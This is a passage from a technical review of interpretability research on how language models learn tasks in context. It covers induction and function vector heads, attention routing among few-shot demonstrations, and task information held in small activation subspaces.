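In Kapl and colleagues' replication, function vector heads again mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in every model, but how much induction heads mattered depended on how the model was built. One model began with four layers and grew to 36 during training by copying blocks of layers. Another ran the same block of eight layers twice in each pass. When they removed many induction heads but kept the function vector heads, both of these models lost more few-shot accuracy than a standard model trained on the same text. So the finding that large models barely need pure induction heads may not hold for every architecture.

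Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and tested them on 19 of Todd and colleagues' tasks. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered accuracy by 23%, 15% and 20% of its original value, respectively. Removing random heads raised accuracy by 17% in the smallest model and lowered it by 4% in the other two. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function vector heads from the removal, so the result is compatible with both accounts.

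They also mixed repeated random sequences into the training text to strengthen induction, but this extra practice at copying evidently did not make the models better at few-shot tasks. In the two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers, while few-shot accuracy hardly changed. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on Todd and colleagues' tasks.

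Induction heads matter most when the task resembles copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on predicting artificial token sequences. Setting all induction heads to zero reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and made a 3-billion-parameter model much worse, while removing other heads had little effect. By contrast, most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translation or naming a capital, require an answer that the prompt does not contain.

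Part of the disagreement is about what counts as induction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes concept induction heads, which copy whole concepts that span several tokens, as well as the usual heads that copy single tokens. It also cites work describing function vector heads as "symbolic induction heads", which apply the same match-and-copy step to abstract variables. A score based on repeated random tokens would miss a head of either kind unless it also copied individual tokens.

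The two groups also do not include every head that few-shot learning depends on. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies addition in which the answer in every demonstration is one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5". A set of heads writes the extra "+1" into the hidden state at the equals sign, with each head supplying a different piece of it. The mechanism resembles induction, except that the heads carry over a function instead of a token. None of these heads was among the model's function vector heads.

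### How the heads change during training

Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads in seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or fell slightly. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as the induction scores, long before strong function vector heads existed, and it kept rising afterwards. Kapl and colleagues also found that function vector heads develop later than induction heads.

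Many induction heads became function vector heads during training. Their induction scores were at first comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads, then fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. They offer two conjectures.

One possible explanation is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. A model would learn copying first because it is simple, and some induction heads would then develop into the more useful function vector heads. This fits the finding that induction heads appear earlier in training, and that they turn into function vector heads but not the reverse. It does not explain the function vector heads whose induction scores were low throughout training.

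The other conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. A head's induction score would then fall because the head also does other things, not because it has stopped performing induction. Yin and Steinhardt think this fits poorly with their ablations, in which removing function vector heads without high induction scores greatly impaired few-shot learning. But their exclusion rule protected only the top 2% of induction heads from removal. A function vector head at the 90th percentile of induction scores was still removed, and it could well have been performing some induction. The ablations are therefore weaker evidence against this conjecture than they seem.

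The first conjecture also has a problem, because induction heads often lose their role anyway. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) identified the induction heads anew at each stage of training in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The ability to copy appeared early and persisted, but the heads responsible for it changed substantially, and some of the dominant ones lost the induction pattern. A falling induction score is therefore common and doesn't necessarily mean that a head is becoming a function vector head. Testing whether induction is a necessary stage would require suppressing it during training and checking whether function vector heads still form, as Yin and Steinhardt recommend.

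The shapes of the two curves are also inconclusive. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads to the training examples that contributed to them and found that these examples were spread evenly over training, even though the induction score jumped. A sudden rise in a score can therefore result from steady learning.

### Heads that recognise the labels and heads that choose one

A head can help with classification by making all the candidate labels more likely than other words, or by favouring the right label over the wrong ones. Yang, Cho and Inoue identify the first with task recognition and the second with task learning, and look for separate heads for each.

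Let $u_y$ be the unembedding vector of label $y$, the direction that raises its score. The vectors of all the labels span a small subspace. If $P$ projects onto this subspace, $a$ is a head's output and $y^*$ is the right label, the two scores are

$$R = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad L = \frac{\text{mean over } y \neq y^* \text{ of } \; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_y)}{R}$$

The recognition score $R$ is high if much of the output lies in the label subspace. The learning score $L$ is high if that part of the output points towards the right label and away from the others.

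For example, suppose "positive" has the vector $(1, 0, 0)$, "negative" has the vector $(0, 1, 0)$, and "positive" is the correct label. A head with output $(2, 2, 0)$ has $R = 2.8$ and $L = 0$, because it promotes both labels equally. A head with output $(0.5, -0.5, 3)$ has $R = 0.7$ and $L = 1.4$, because most of its output is unrelated to the labels but the rest separates them perfectly.

Yang, Cho and Inoue tested six models of 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets with eight demonstrations, and they report most results for Llama 3 8B. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from almost 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model usually still answered with a label, but more often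 the wrong one.

They then changed the prompt to disrupt each job in turn. Scrambling the letters of each demonstration text left no mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, but removing the recognition heads was still very damaging. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", the learning heads still mattered but the recognition heads hardly did. This is good evidence that the two groups do different jobs. The second result also suggests that the recognition heads are specific to the original label words, since some other part of the model must have recognised the new ones.

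Induction heads resembled recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning. Removing induction heads mainly made the model answer with words that were not labels. This fits literal copying, in which an induction head at the last token attends to the earlier labels and promotes all of them. The learning heads attend mostly to the test input. If they apply a mapping from the demonstrations, that mapping must have reached the hidden states they read, or the last token, in an earlier layer.

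Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, reach a similar view of induction heads by following the last token's hidden state through seven models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. In the early layers, the hidden states of test inputs with different correct labels move apart. In the later layers, the direction that separates them aligns with the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors, which lets the model turn the separation into an answer. Their ablations link previous-token heads to the separation and induction heads to the alignment. Demonstrations improved accuracy mainly through the alignment, since the hidden states were almost as well separated without them.

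Vectors built from recognition heads and learning heads also suit different tasks. Yang, Cho and Inoue added up the outputs of recognition heads and injected the sum into zero-shot prompts, which restored few-shot accuracy in classification. A vector from learning heads helped less there, but it worked better for writing short film reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed set of labels.

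Equating function vector heads with recognition heads would be too simple, although Yang, Cho and Inoue come close to doing so. The function vector score uses prompts with shuffled labels, which already show every possible label. A head that raised all of them equally would do little to restore the right answer, so a high score should require at least some information about which answer is correct.

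## How attention weighs the examples

Function vector heads attend mainly to the outputs in the demonstrations, but some outputs can get several times as much attention as others. The attention-steering hypothesis predicts that these shares depend on what the demonstrations contain, and that changing the shares changes how well the model does the task. If the shares depended only on position, for instance because the heads attend more to the end of the prompt, the demonstrations would steer attention very little.

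### Label words as collection points

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) presented an early version of this idea in *Label Words are Anchors*. They traced how information travels through classification prompts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J. The four datasets covered film reviews, question types, news topics and emotions, with one demonstration per class.

To estimate how much each attention weight matters, they multiplied it by the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. With $A_h(i,j)$ for the attention that head $h$ at token $i$ pays to token $j$, the importance of the flow from $j$ to $i$ in a layer is

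$$I(i,j) = \left|\, \sum_h A_h(i,j)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h(i,j)} \right|$$

Information flowed strongly from the text of the demonstrations to the label words in the early layers, while the flow from the label words to the last token dominated in the later layers. Wang, Li and colleagues concluded that label words act as "anchors", which collect information about the demonstrations and pass it to the last token.

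One test of the collecting step stopped the label words from attending to anything before them. This changed the models' answers a lot when done in the first five layers, but made little difference when done in the last five layers or to randomly chosen other words.

The evidence for the reading step was at first only a correlation. In the later layers, the last token's attention to a label word predicted the model's answer with an AUC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a head might attend more to "Positive" because the model was already likely to give that answer.

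They then multiplied the attention to each label word by a learned factor, with separate factors for every head and layer, trained on four extra examples per class. GPT-2 XL's average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 68.6%. Putting the extra examples into the prompt instead lowered it to 46.9%. So changing where the model attends can improve its answers a great deal. However, the factors are the same for every test input, so they probably work mainly by correcting a general bias towards some labels. The largest gain, from 61% to 90% on film reviews with only two labels, fits this explanation.

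Wang, Li and colleagues also tested GPT-J with only the hidden states of the label words and of formatting words such as "Review:". It reached 55.6% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for the full prompt. With just the text of those words it reached 40.8%, so their hidden states carry information that the words themselves lack. The hidden states of other words also carry such information, since the best of 20 random selections of them reached 52.3%.

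These results cover only classification in older models of up to 6 billion parameters. But the label tokens in Gao and Gao's newer models also store the class of the sentence before them, and little else about the sentence matters. Replacing a demonstration's sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

### Demonstrations that inform one another

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can do a task when each label word collects information only from its own demonstration. They used Gemma 2 2B on copying words, capitalising them, putting verbs into the past tense, naming capital cities and naming an athlete's sport. With the full prompt, the model scored between 88 and 100% on these tasks.

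They cut the link from one token to another by replacing the keys and values that the second token reads from the first. The replacements came from a prompt in which random words took the place of all inputs and outputs. They did this in every layer and every head at once. In what they call the parallel circuit, they kept only three kinds of link:

- from each demonstration's input to its own output
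- from each output to the last token
- from the test input to the last token

The parallel circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalisation and capital cities, because it lacked links between demonstrations. Restoring links from one input to the next, or from one output to the next, brought accuracy with ten demonstrations to at least 90% of the full model's. Capitalisation also needed links between more distant outputs. The same circuits worked in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the model.

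Gemma therefore seems to process the prompt in two stages. In the lower half of the model, later demonstrations pick up information from earlier ones, a step Bakalova and colleagues call contextualisation. In the middle and upper layers, the last token aggregates the results. The function vector heads mostly belong to this second stage.

One experiment tested what information the last token uses by replacing the keys and values at the outputs with ones from other prompts. Replacements from different demonstrations of the same task did not hurt performance, so the last token did not depend on the particular words. Replacements from wrongly paired demonstrations, such as "France → London", made the model fail on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy as long as the inputs were athletes and the outputs were sports. This gives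 a concrete reason for Min and colleagues' finding that random labels often do little damage, since for some tasks the kinds of input and output are enough to identify the task.

The links between demonstrations mostly carried information about the kind of input or output to expect. They mattered much more when demonstrations were ambiguous. For example, "put → put" is a correct past tense, but it also fits the task of copying the input. Bakalova and colleagues gave the model ten demonstrations, seven of them ambiguous. The full model still scored 95%, but the parallel circuit scored 56%, compared with 93% on ordinary past-tense prompts. The circuit's errors were mostly copies of the test input.

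The evidence suggests that the exchange of information helps because the ambiguous demonstrations change how the model represents the clear ones, rather than because the clear ones help later layers interpret the ambiguous ones. Replacing the keys and values at the ambiguous outputs had little effect, but replacing them at the clear outputs lowered accuracy sharply, even when the replacements came from a prompt with only clear demonstrations. A clear demonstration was therefore useful only if its hidden states contained information from the ambiguous ones around it.

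Since this test replaced keys and values together, it leaves open whether the clear demonstrations attracted more attention or passed on different content.

### One vector per demonstration

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang et al., 2026) addresses this question with experiments on six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The detailed results are mainly for Gemma 2 2B. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Gemma circuit, but it has no connection with the 2023 work on label words.

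Todd and colleagues had averaged head outputs over many prompts. Wang and colleagues instead calculated a separate function vector for each prompt. Then they let the last token attend to only one demonstration and the test input, and calculated the vector again. Repeating this for each of the $n$ demonstrations gives vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_n$. They fitted

$$v_{\text{full}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

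where the weight $w_i$ for each position had to be the same for a whole batch of prompts. The sum came close to the full vector. The mean cosine similarity was at least 0.925, and the mean $R^2$, the share of the variation that the fit explains, was at least 0.875.

A head's output is by definition a weighted sum of value vectors, but that alone doesn't guarantee this result, because the attention weights depend on the whole prompt. Hiding the other demonstrations changes the last token's hidden state in early layers, which in turn changes its later query vectors and all the inputs to the function vector heads. If the demonstrations interacted strongly at this stage, no fixed set of weights would work for many prompts.

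As a baseline, Wang and colleagues used individual vectors from the wrong prompts. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85 and $R^2$ often 0.70 to 0.80, so much of the fit reflects what all vectors for a task have in common. The correct vectors fit clearly better, which means the sum also captures something about the individual prompt. When the researchers randomly rearranged the vectors' coordinates and flipped their signs, the fit fell to almost nothing.

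When injected into zero-shot prompts, the reconstructed vectors also recovered most of the accuracy of the full function vectors. A smaller test with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two Gemma models, gave looser fits, with cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.92 in the intact models. The reconstructed vectors still reached 82 to 112% of the full vectors' accuracy.

### Clear and ambiguous demonstrations

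If a function vector is roughly a weighted sum, the weights determine which demonstrations count most. Wang and colleagues studied them with prompts that mix clear and ambiguous demonstrations, at about two ambiguous ones for each clear one. This makes the task possible to identify but not obvious. They built five such tasks:

| Task | Ambiguous demonstration | Clear demonstration |
|---|---|---|
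| Present to past tense | let → let | make → made |
| English to French | menu → menu | soldier → soldat |
| Capitalise a word | Jupiter → Jupiter | indigo → Indigo |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese | 堂 → 堂 | 卫 → 衛 |
| English to Japanese | university → 大学 (also correct Chinese) | onion → 玉ねぎ |

One experiment compared the intact model with a version masked to block attention between demonstrations, so that each demonstration's keys and values depend only on that demonstration.

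On ordinary tasks, the function vector heads of the masked model mostly gave more attention to recent demonstrations. On ambiguous tasks, they also gave more attention to the clear ones. In a key-patching test, Wang and colleagues kept the last token's query vector fixed and replaced the keys of the ambiguous demonstrations with keys of clear ones from other prompts. Each replacement had the same number of tokens, so no position shifted. The heads then stopped giving the clear demonstrations extra attention, and their attention again depended mainly on position. Giving the clear demonstrations ambiguous keys had the same effect, so the preference for clear demonstrations was already present in the keys.

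The preference for clear demonstrations became much stronger when information could pass between demonstrations. On past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them clear, an even split would have given the clear ones 30% of the attention to demonstrations. They received 32% in the masked model, so on this task the preference in the isolated keys was very weak. In the intact model they received 61%, or about 20% each on average, while the ambiguous ones averaged less than 6%.

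The fitted weights in the sum changed in the same direction. These are from Gemma 2 2B with five demonstrations, and in the ambiguous prompts the second and fourth are the clear ones:

| Task and model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous past tense, masked | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous past tense, intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Capital cities, masked | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
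| Capital cities, intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

On the past-tense task, the last demonstration had the largest weight in the masked model, although that demonstration was ambiguous. In the intact model, its weight was close to zero.

On ordinary tasks, communication between demonstrations instead reduced the preference for recent demonstrations without picking out particular ones. With ten demonstrations, it moved the centre of the attention about half a position towards the start of the prompt, for example from 5.98 to 5.44 on capital cities, and left the attention spread almost evenly. A model can also correct such a preference through the scores it gives to labels. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads in Qwen3-4B that lower the score of whichever label appeared last. Removing them nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards the most recent label.

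### Separating routing from content

More attention to clear demonstrations should produce a better function vector, but communication between demonstrations also changes their value vectors, which might cause the improvement instead. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues tested all four combinations of routing and content from the intact and masked models. $F(QK, V)$ is again the accuracy of the resulting function vector on zero-shot prompts, here at the best layer and strength.

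Suppose the four accuracies were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Content from masked model | Content from intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Routing from masked model | $F(0,0) = 0.40$ | $F(0,1) = 0.45$ |
| Routing from intact model | $F(1,0) = 0.60$ | $F(1,1) = 0.70$ |

The total gain is 0.30. Routing contributes 0.20 if we change it first, but 0.25 if we change the content first. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, takes the average of the two orders:

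$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25) = 0.225$$

$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10) = 0.075$$

The two shares always add up to the total gain. In this example, changing both together gains 0.05 more than the sum of the gains from changing each alone, and the method splits that extra 0.05 equally between the two shares.

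Wang and colleagues calculated both shares for every combination of model, task, number of demonstrations and, for ambiguous tasks, arrangement of the clear demonstrations. They counted a share as a real contribution if it was at least 0.05, or 5 percentage points of accuracy:

| Contribution of at least 0.05 | Ambiguous tasks | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Routing only | 93 | 25 |
| Content only | 3 | 5 |
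| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |
| Total | 180 | 90 |

On ambiguous tasks, routing contributed in 146 of 180 cases and content in 56. On ordinary tasks, communication between demonstrations often brought no gain, which is unsurprising if every demonstration already identifies the task.

The effects of content were also less predictable, and some were harmful. Content contributed in 22 of 30 ambiguous cases in Gemma 2 9B, but in only 3 of 30 in Gemma 2 27B and 1 of 30 in Llama 3.1 8B. Separately, Wang and colleagues compared average function vectors with masked and intact content, keeping the intact model's routing in both. The cosine similarities were roughly 0.75 to 0.98, so the content changed the vector's direction moderately. Wang and colleagues could not explain when such a change helps.

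This is the most direct evidence for attention steering among the demonstrations. It shows that information from some demonstrations changes how much the last token attends to others, and that this improves the resulting task representation. It does not show that routing matters more than content for in-context learning as a whole, because routing only sets the weights on the demonstrations' value vectors. Even the baseline, $F(0,0)$, uses the value vectors of every demonstration, and the function vector consists of what the heads copy from them.

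The split also describes only the last step. In the lower layers, attention passes information between demonstrations by copying value content into hidden states. Once that information reaches the keys that the last token matches, it counts as routing in the experiment.

The results are also limited to short mappings from one word or phrase to another, with ambiguity that Wang and colleagues built in by hand. They selected the function vector heads in advance by their effect on the answer, for instance 20 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B. The results describe how those heads form a vector, and other heads may use the demonstrations differently.

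### What sets the routing

The last token's query vector can carry information from both the test input and the demonstrations. In many theoretical models of in-context learning, the test input is decisive. A simple version, for demonstrations with numerical inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$, predicts

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. If $x_1 = (1, 0)$ has the output 3, $x_2 = (0, 1)$ has the output 5 and $\eta = 1$, then a test input of $(1, 0)$ gives the prediction 3. The demonstration most similar to the test input has the most influence.

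Bakalova and colleagues found no sign of this in Gemma. They replaced the queries or keys for the links to the last token with those from other valid prompts for the same task, which destroyed any similarity between particular demonstrations and the test input. Accuracy hardly changed on any of their five tasks.

To study the two sources of information separately, Wang and colleagues made one set of prompts with demonstrations from an unrelated task and another with a different test input. They then inserted the last token's query vectors from these prompts into the original run.

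On most ambiguous tasks, the demonstrations themselves determined which of them the heads attended to most. When the heads used queries from prompts with unrelated demonstrations, their attention moved from the clear demonstrations to the ambiguous ones, and the function vector became much less accurate. Using queries from prompts with a different test input mostly reduced the heads' total attention to the demonstrations, and accuracy fell less.

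Capitalisation was the exception. Changing the test input disturbed the preference for clear demonstrations more than changing the demonstrations did, and it also reduced accuracy more. This may be because the clear demonstrations have lowercase inputs such as "indigo", so a lowercase test input already shows which demonstrations are relevant. The exception also suggests that the demonstrations' larger effect in the other tasks isn't only due to the number of tokens changed. Replacing all the demonstrations changes many more tokens than replacing the test input, so token count alone would have produced the same pattern in capitalisation.

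Ordinary tasks had no consistent pattern. The routing depended more on the test input for capital cities and more on the demonstrations for the past tense. In some cases, either source alone was enough for the routing.

An exploratory test suggests that the query vector does not have to identify the exact task. Wang and colleagues took queries from prompts whose demonstrations repeated their inputs or reversed the mapping. In many cases the function vector's accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of the original. It may be enough for the demonstrations to move the query into roughly the right region of activation space, where it matches the useful keys.

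The heads in Gao and Gao's circuit do match the test input to the demonstrations, which seems to conflict with these findings, but Gao and Gao's prompts pose a different problem. If "foo" labels pleasant events and "bar" unpleasant ones, the model has to find the demonstrations with the same class as the test sentence, because the others have the wrong label. When the task is to name a capital, every demonstration shows the same operation, so "France → Paris" is not much more useful than the others for a test input of "Belgium". A demonstration's usefulness then depends on how clearly it identifies the task. Wang and colleagues also derived this preference in a simplified model with one attention head and two possible tasks, where any optimal solution that beats chance gives less attention to ambiguous demonstrations than to clear ones.

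The demonstrations also affect routing in Gao and Gao's circuit. Heads in the early layers detect whether any label has appeared twice. If one has, their output lowers the score that the later heads give to the first token of the prompt, which leaves more attention for the labels. Otherwise, the later heads attend mostly to the first token and favour no label.

### Steering attention without demonstrations

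If demonstrations work by changing attention scores, it should be possible to change the scores directly and leave the demonstrations out. *Towards Generalizable Implicit In-Context Learning with Attention Routing* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called In-Context Routing. A version for the machine learning conference ICML is titled *Train Once, Reuse Everywhere*.

The method starts by extracting directions in query and key space that recur when models process few-shot prompts for different tasks. A small trained network, the router, then uses the test input to set how strongly each direction is applied. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (Woo, Shin and Hwang, 2026) describes the router as combining directions from several tasks. The combined directions change the attention scores before the softmax. Adding 1 to a token's score makes its weight about 2.7 times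 as large relative to the other tokens' weights, without changing its value vector.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets and reported better results than earlier methods that inject vectors, including on kinds of task that the router had not seen in training. The method did much worse in the comparison by Xiong and colleagues in October 2026, who trained it on only 8, 32 or 128 examples. They compared it with their task operators, which replay averaged changes to the attention outputs and need no training:

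| Model and task | Routing, 8 examples | Routing, 32 | Routing, 128 | Task operator, 8 examples | Eight demonstrations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, remove duplicates | 10.2% | 6.2% | 13.3% | 17.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, translation | 3.9% | 6.2% | 4.7% | 67.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, remove duplicates | 32.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, translation | 2.3% | 4.7% | 5.5% | 67.2% | 68.8% |

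Without demonstrations or any intervention, both models scored 0% on both tasks. In-Context Routing therefore considerably improved the larger model's ability to remove duplicates, but had almost no effect on translation.

One possible reason follows from the identity $u = w\,u' + b$, where $b$ is what a head copies from the demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, so new attention scores can only change how the heads read the test input and the formatting around it. That could be enough for removing duplicates from a list, which mostly requires copying the right parts of the test input. Translation also requires the information that the answer should be in French, and changing attention within the test input may not supply it.

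The comparison is too small to settle the matter. It covers only two tasks, and a router meant to learn patterns across many tasks is at a disadvantage with so few training examples. Still, more examples hardly helped with translation, and the task operator, which also restores the missing content, came close to the accuracy of real demonstrations. Woo and colleagues also intervene on the attention outputs instead of the scores. They fit a correction that depends on the current input. On 12 classification datasets, it raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 73.5% to 80.7%, slightly above the 78.6% the model reached with demonstrations.

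## Task information in low-dimensional regions of activation space

A hidden state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, far more than it takes to encode which of a few dozen tasks the demonstrations show. If the task information lies in a small subspace, a researcher can change it without changing the rest of the hidden state, and can study what each direction in the subspace represents. Simple addition is the most complete example so far.

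### Adding a constant

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "5→12#31→38#60→", in which every output is the input plus a fixed number $k$ (here 7, so the answer is 67). With inputs from 1 to 100, values of $k$ from 1 to 30 and five demonstrations per prompt, the model was right 87% of the time. All 30 tasks have the same format and draw on the same inputs, so differences between their hidden states can't come from something like French words in the prompt.

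To find the heads that carry $k$, Hu and colleagues built function vectors, but they did not rank the heads one at a time as Todd and colleagues had done. They gave each of the 1,024 heads a coefficient $c_h$ between 0 and 1 and optimised all the coefficients together. With $\bar{a}_h^{\,k}$ for head $h$'s average output on prompts that add $k$, the vector is

$$v_k(c) = \sum_h c_h\, \bar{a}_h^{\,k}$$

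They added this vector to the last token's hidden state on zero-shot prompts such as "60→" and minimised

$$-\,\text{average of } \ln P\big(x + k \mid x,\, v_k(c)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_h c_h$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second is a penalty that pushes a coefficient to zero unless its head helps enough. After optimisation, 33 heads had coefficients above 0.2, and the rest were below 0.01. The coefficients also worked for five values of $k$ that the optimisation had not used.

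The plain sum of these 33 heads' average outputs gave 85% accuracy on zero-shot prompts. The 33 heads ranked highest by Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect gave only 31%, and the two sets shared 13 heads. For this task, then, ranking heads individually missed a much more effective combination.

Many of the 33 heads might only make the model answer with a number. To test this, Hu and colleagues replaced a head's average for one value of $k$ with its average over all values, which keeps its general contribution but removes the information about $k$. With 30 of the 33 heads averaged this way, accuracy was still 79%. When they kept only one of the remaining three heads, which are in layers 13 and 15, and averaged the other 32, the best head reached only 21% at its normal strength but 85% when its output was multiplied by six. A single head can therefore carry nearly all the information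 about $k$ that the task requires.

The model also depends on these heads when it has real demonstrations. On ordinary five-shot prompts, fixing the three heads at their averages cut accuracy from 87% to 43%, while fixing any other three of the 33 heads almost never lowered it below 86%. The remaining 43% accuracy must come from other heads.

### Units and tens

Each head's output has 128 dimensions before the matrix $W_O$ is applied. For each head, Hu and colleagues analyzed the 30 average outputs, one for each $k$, with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions captured 97% of the variation in each of the three heads. Keeping only those six directions per head lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%.

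The positions along these directions rise and fall in waves as $k$ increases. Hu and colleagues recombined the six directions to obtain six nearly pure waves, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the units digit of $k$, because these periods all divide 10. For example, each has the same value at 7, 17 and 27. The waves with periods 25 and 50 change slowly and give the rough size of $k$, from which the model can get the tens digit.

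For illustration, suppose that all the waves are cosines, except for a sine as the second wave of period 10 (the real ones are shifted):

| $k$ | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 10, sine | Period 25 | Period 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
| 17 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.59 | −0.64 | 0.43 |

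The rows for 7 and 17 differ only in the last two of their six numbers. If we replaced those two numbers in the row for 7 with the ones from the row for 17, the vector would mean "add 17", and the answer to "60→" should change from 67 to 77.

Hu and colleagues tested this division by projection. When they kept only the four units dimensions of a head's output, the model mostly got the units digit right, even when the full answer was wrong. When they removed those four dimensions, almost all the errors involved a wrong units digit. Removing only the direction with period 2, which separates odd from even, did little harm. This isn't surprising, since the two waves of period 10 already determine whether $k$ is odd.

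The information about $k$ comes mostly from the output tokens of the demonstrations. The last arrow attends most to these tokens, and the content the head copies from them is also strongest in the six dimensions. In prompts that mix different rules, such as "5→8#20→31", each output token contributes its own difference, 3 at "8" and 11 at "31". The model has therefore already computed the difference at each output token, and the head copies it as value content.

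The signals from different demonstrations also depend on one another. Across prompts with the same $k$, when the signal at one output token was weak, the signals at others tended to be stronger. Hu and colleagues interpret this as self-correction, in which later demonstrations make up for errors in earlier ones, but they don't know how it works. Self-correction would require information to pass between demonstrations, which Bakalova and colleagues observed in Gemma 2.

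This is strong evidence that a small region represents the task and causally affects the model's behavior. However, the evidence comes from one model and from tasks that lie along a number line. Tasks such as "translate into French" or "name the capital" have no obvious equivalent of a units digit.

### Regression inside and outside a subspace

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, give a more general argument for small task subspaces, based on linear regression. In their setup, each input $x$ has $d$ dimensions, but the output $y$ depends only on the input's position $z$ within an $r$-dimensional concept subspace. A task is a list of weights $\beta$, with $y = \beta \cdot z$, and the demonstrations reveal $\beta$. The learner isn't told that the rest of the input, $t$, is irrelevant.

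Tang and colleagues assume that the learner uses ridge regression, which fits the data by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Its prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(x) = \hat{\beta} \cdot z + \Delta(x)$$

The first part is the prediction from regression on $z$ alone. The second part, $\Delta$, is leakage from outside the subspace, which arises when irrelevant dimensions happen to covary with relevant ones in the demonstrations.

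Suppose the inputs are $(z, t)$, the true rule is $y = 3z$, and the penalty is very small. The single demonstration $(1, 1) \to 3$ doesn't determine which coordinate matters, so the learner gives each a weight of 1.5. For the test input $(1, 0)$ it predicts 1.5. Regression on $z$ alone would predict the correct value, 3, so the leakage is −1.5. A second demonstration, $(1, -1) \to 3$, removes the ambiguity, so the weights become 3 and 0 and the leakage disappears.

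Tang and colleagues prove that the error inside the subspace depends on $r$ and not on $d$, and that it shrinks as $1/M$ for $M$ demonstrations. The leakage shrinks more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{M}$, and grows with irrelevant variation in the inputs. These results are for regression, and they say that the results only motivate a hypothesis about transformers. If a language model does something similar, then patching a small subspace from a good prompt into a bad one should restore most of the model's performance, and patching all the other dimensions should not.

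They tested this with 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, and twelve demonstrations per prompt. The bad prompts had shuffled labels. For the subspace, they took the directions in the last token's hidden state that vary together with the unembedding vectors of the correct answers, keeping enough to account for 98% of this shared variation. In another test, the demonstrations gave either French or Spanish translations, and they patched from a French prompt into a Spanish one.

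| Patched from the good prompt | Llama 3 8B, facts | Qwen2.5-7B, facts | Llama 3 8B, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Concept subspace | 60.5% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| All other dimensions | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Entire hidden state | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Good prompt, no patch needed | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |

The subspaces had 73, 45 and 92 dimensions, at most 2.2% of the hidden state. For facts in Llama 3, the patch recovered 79% of the gap between the two prompts.

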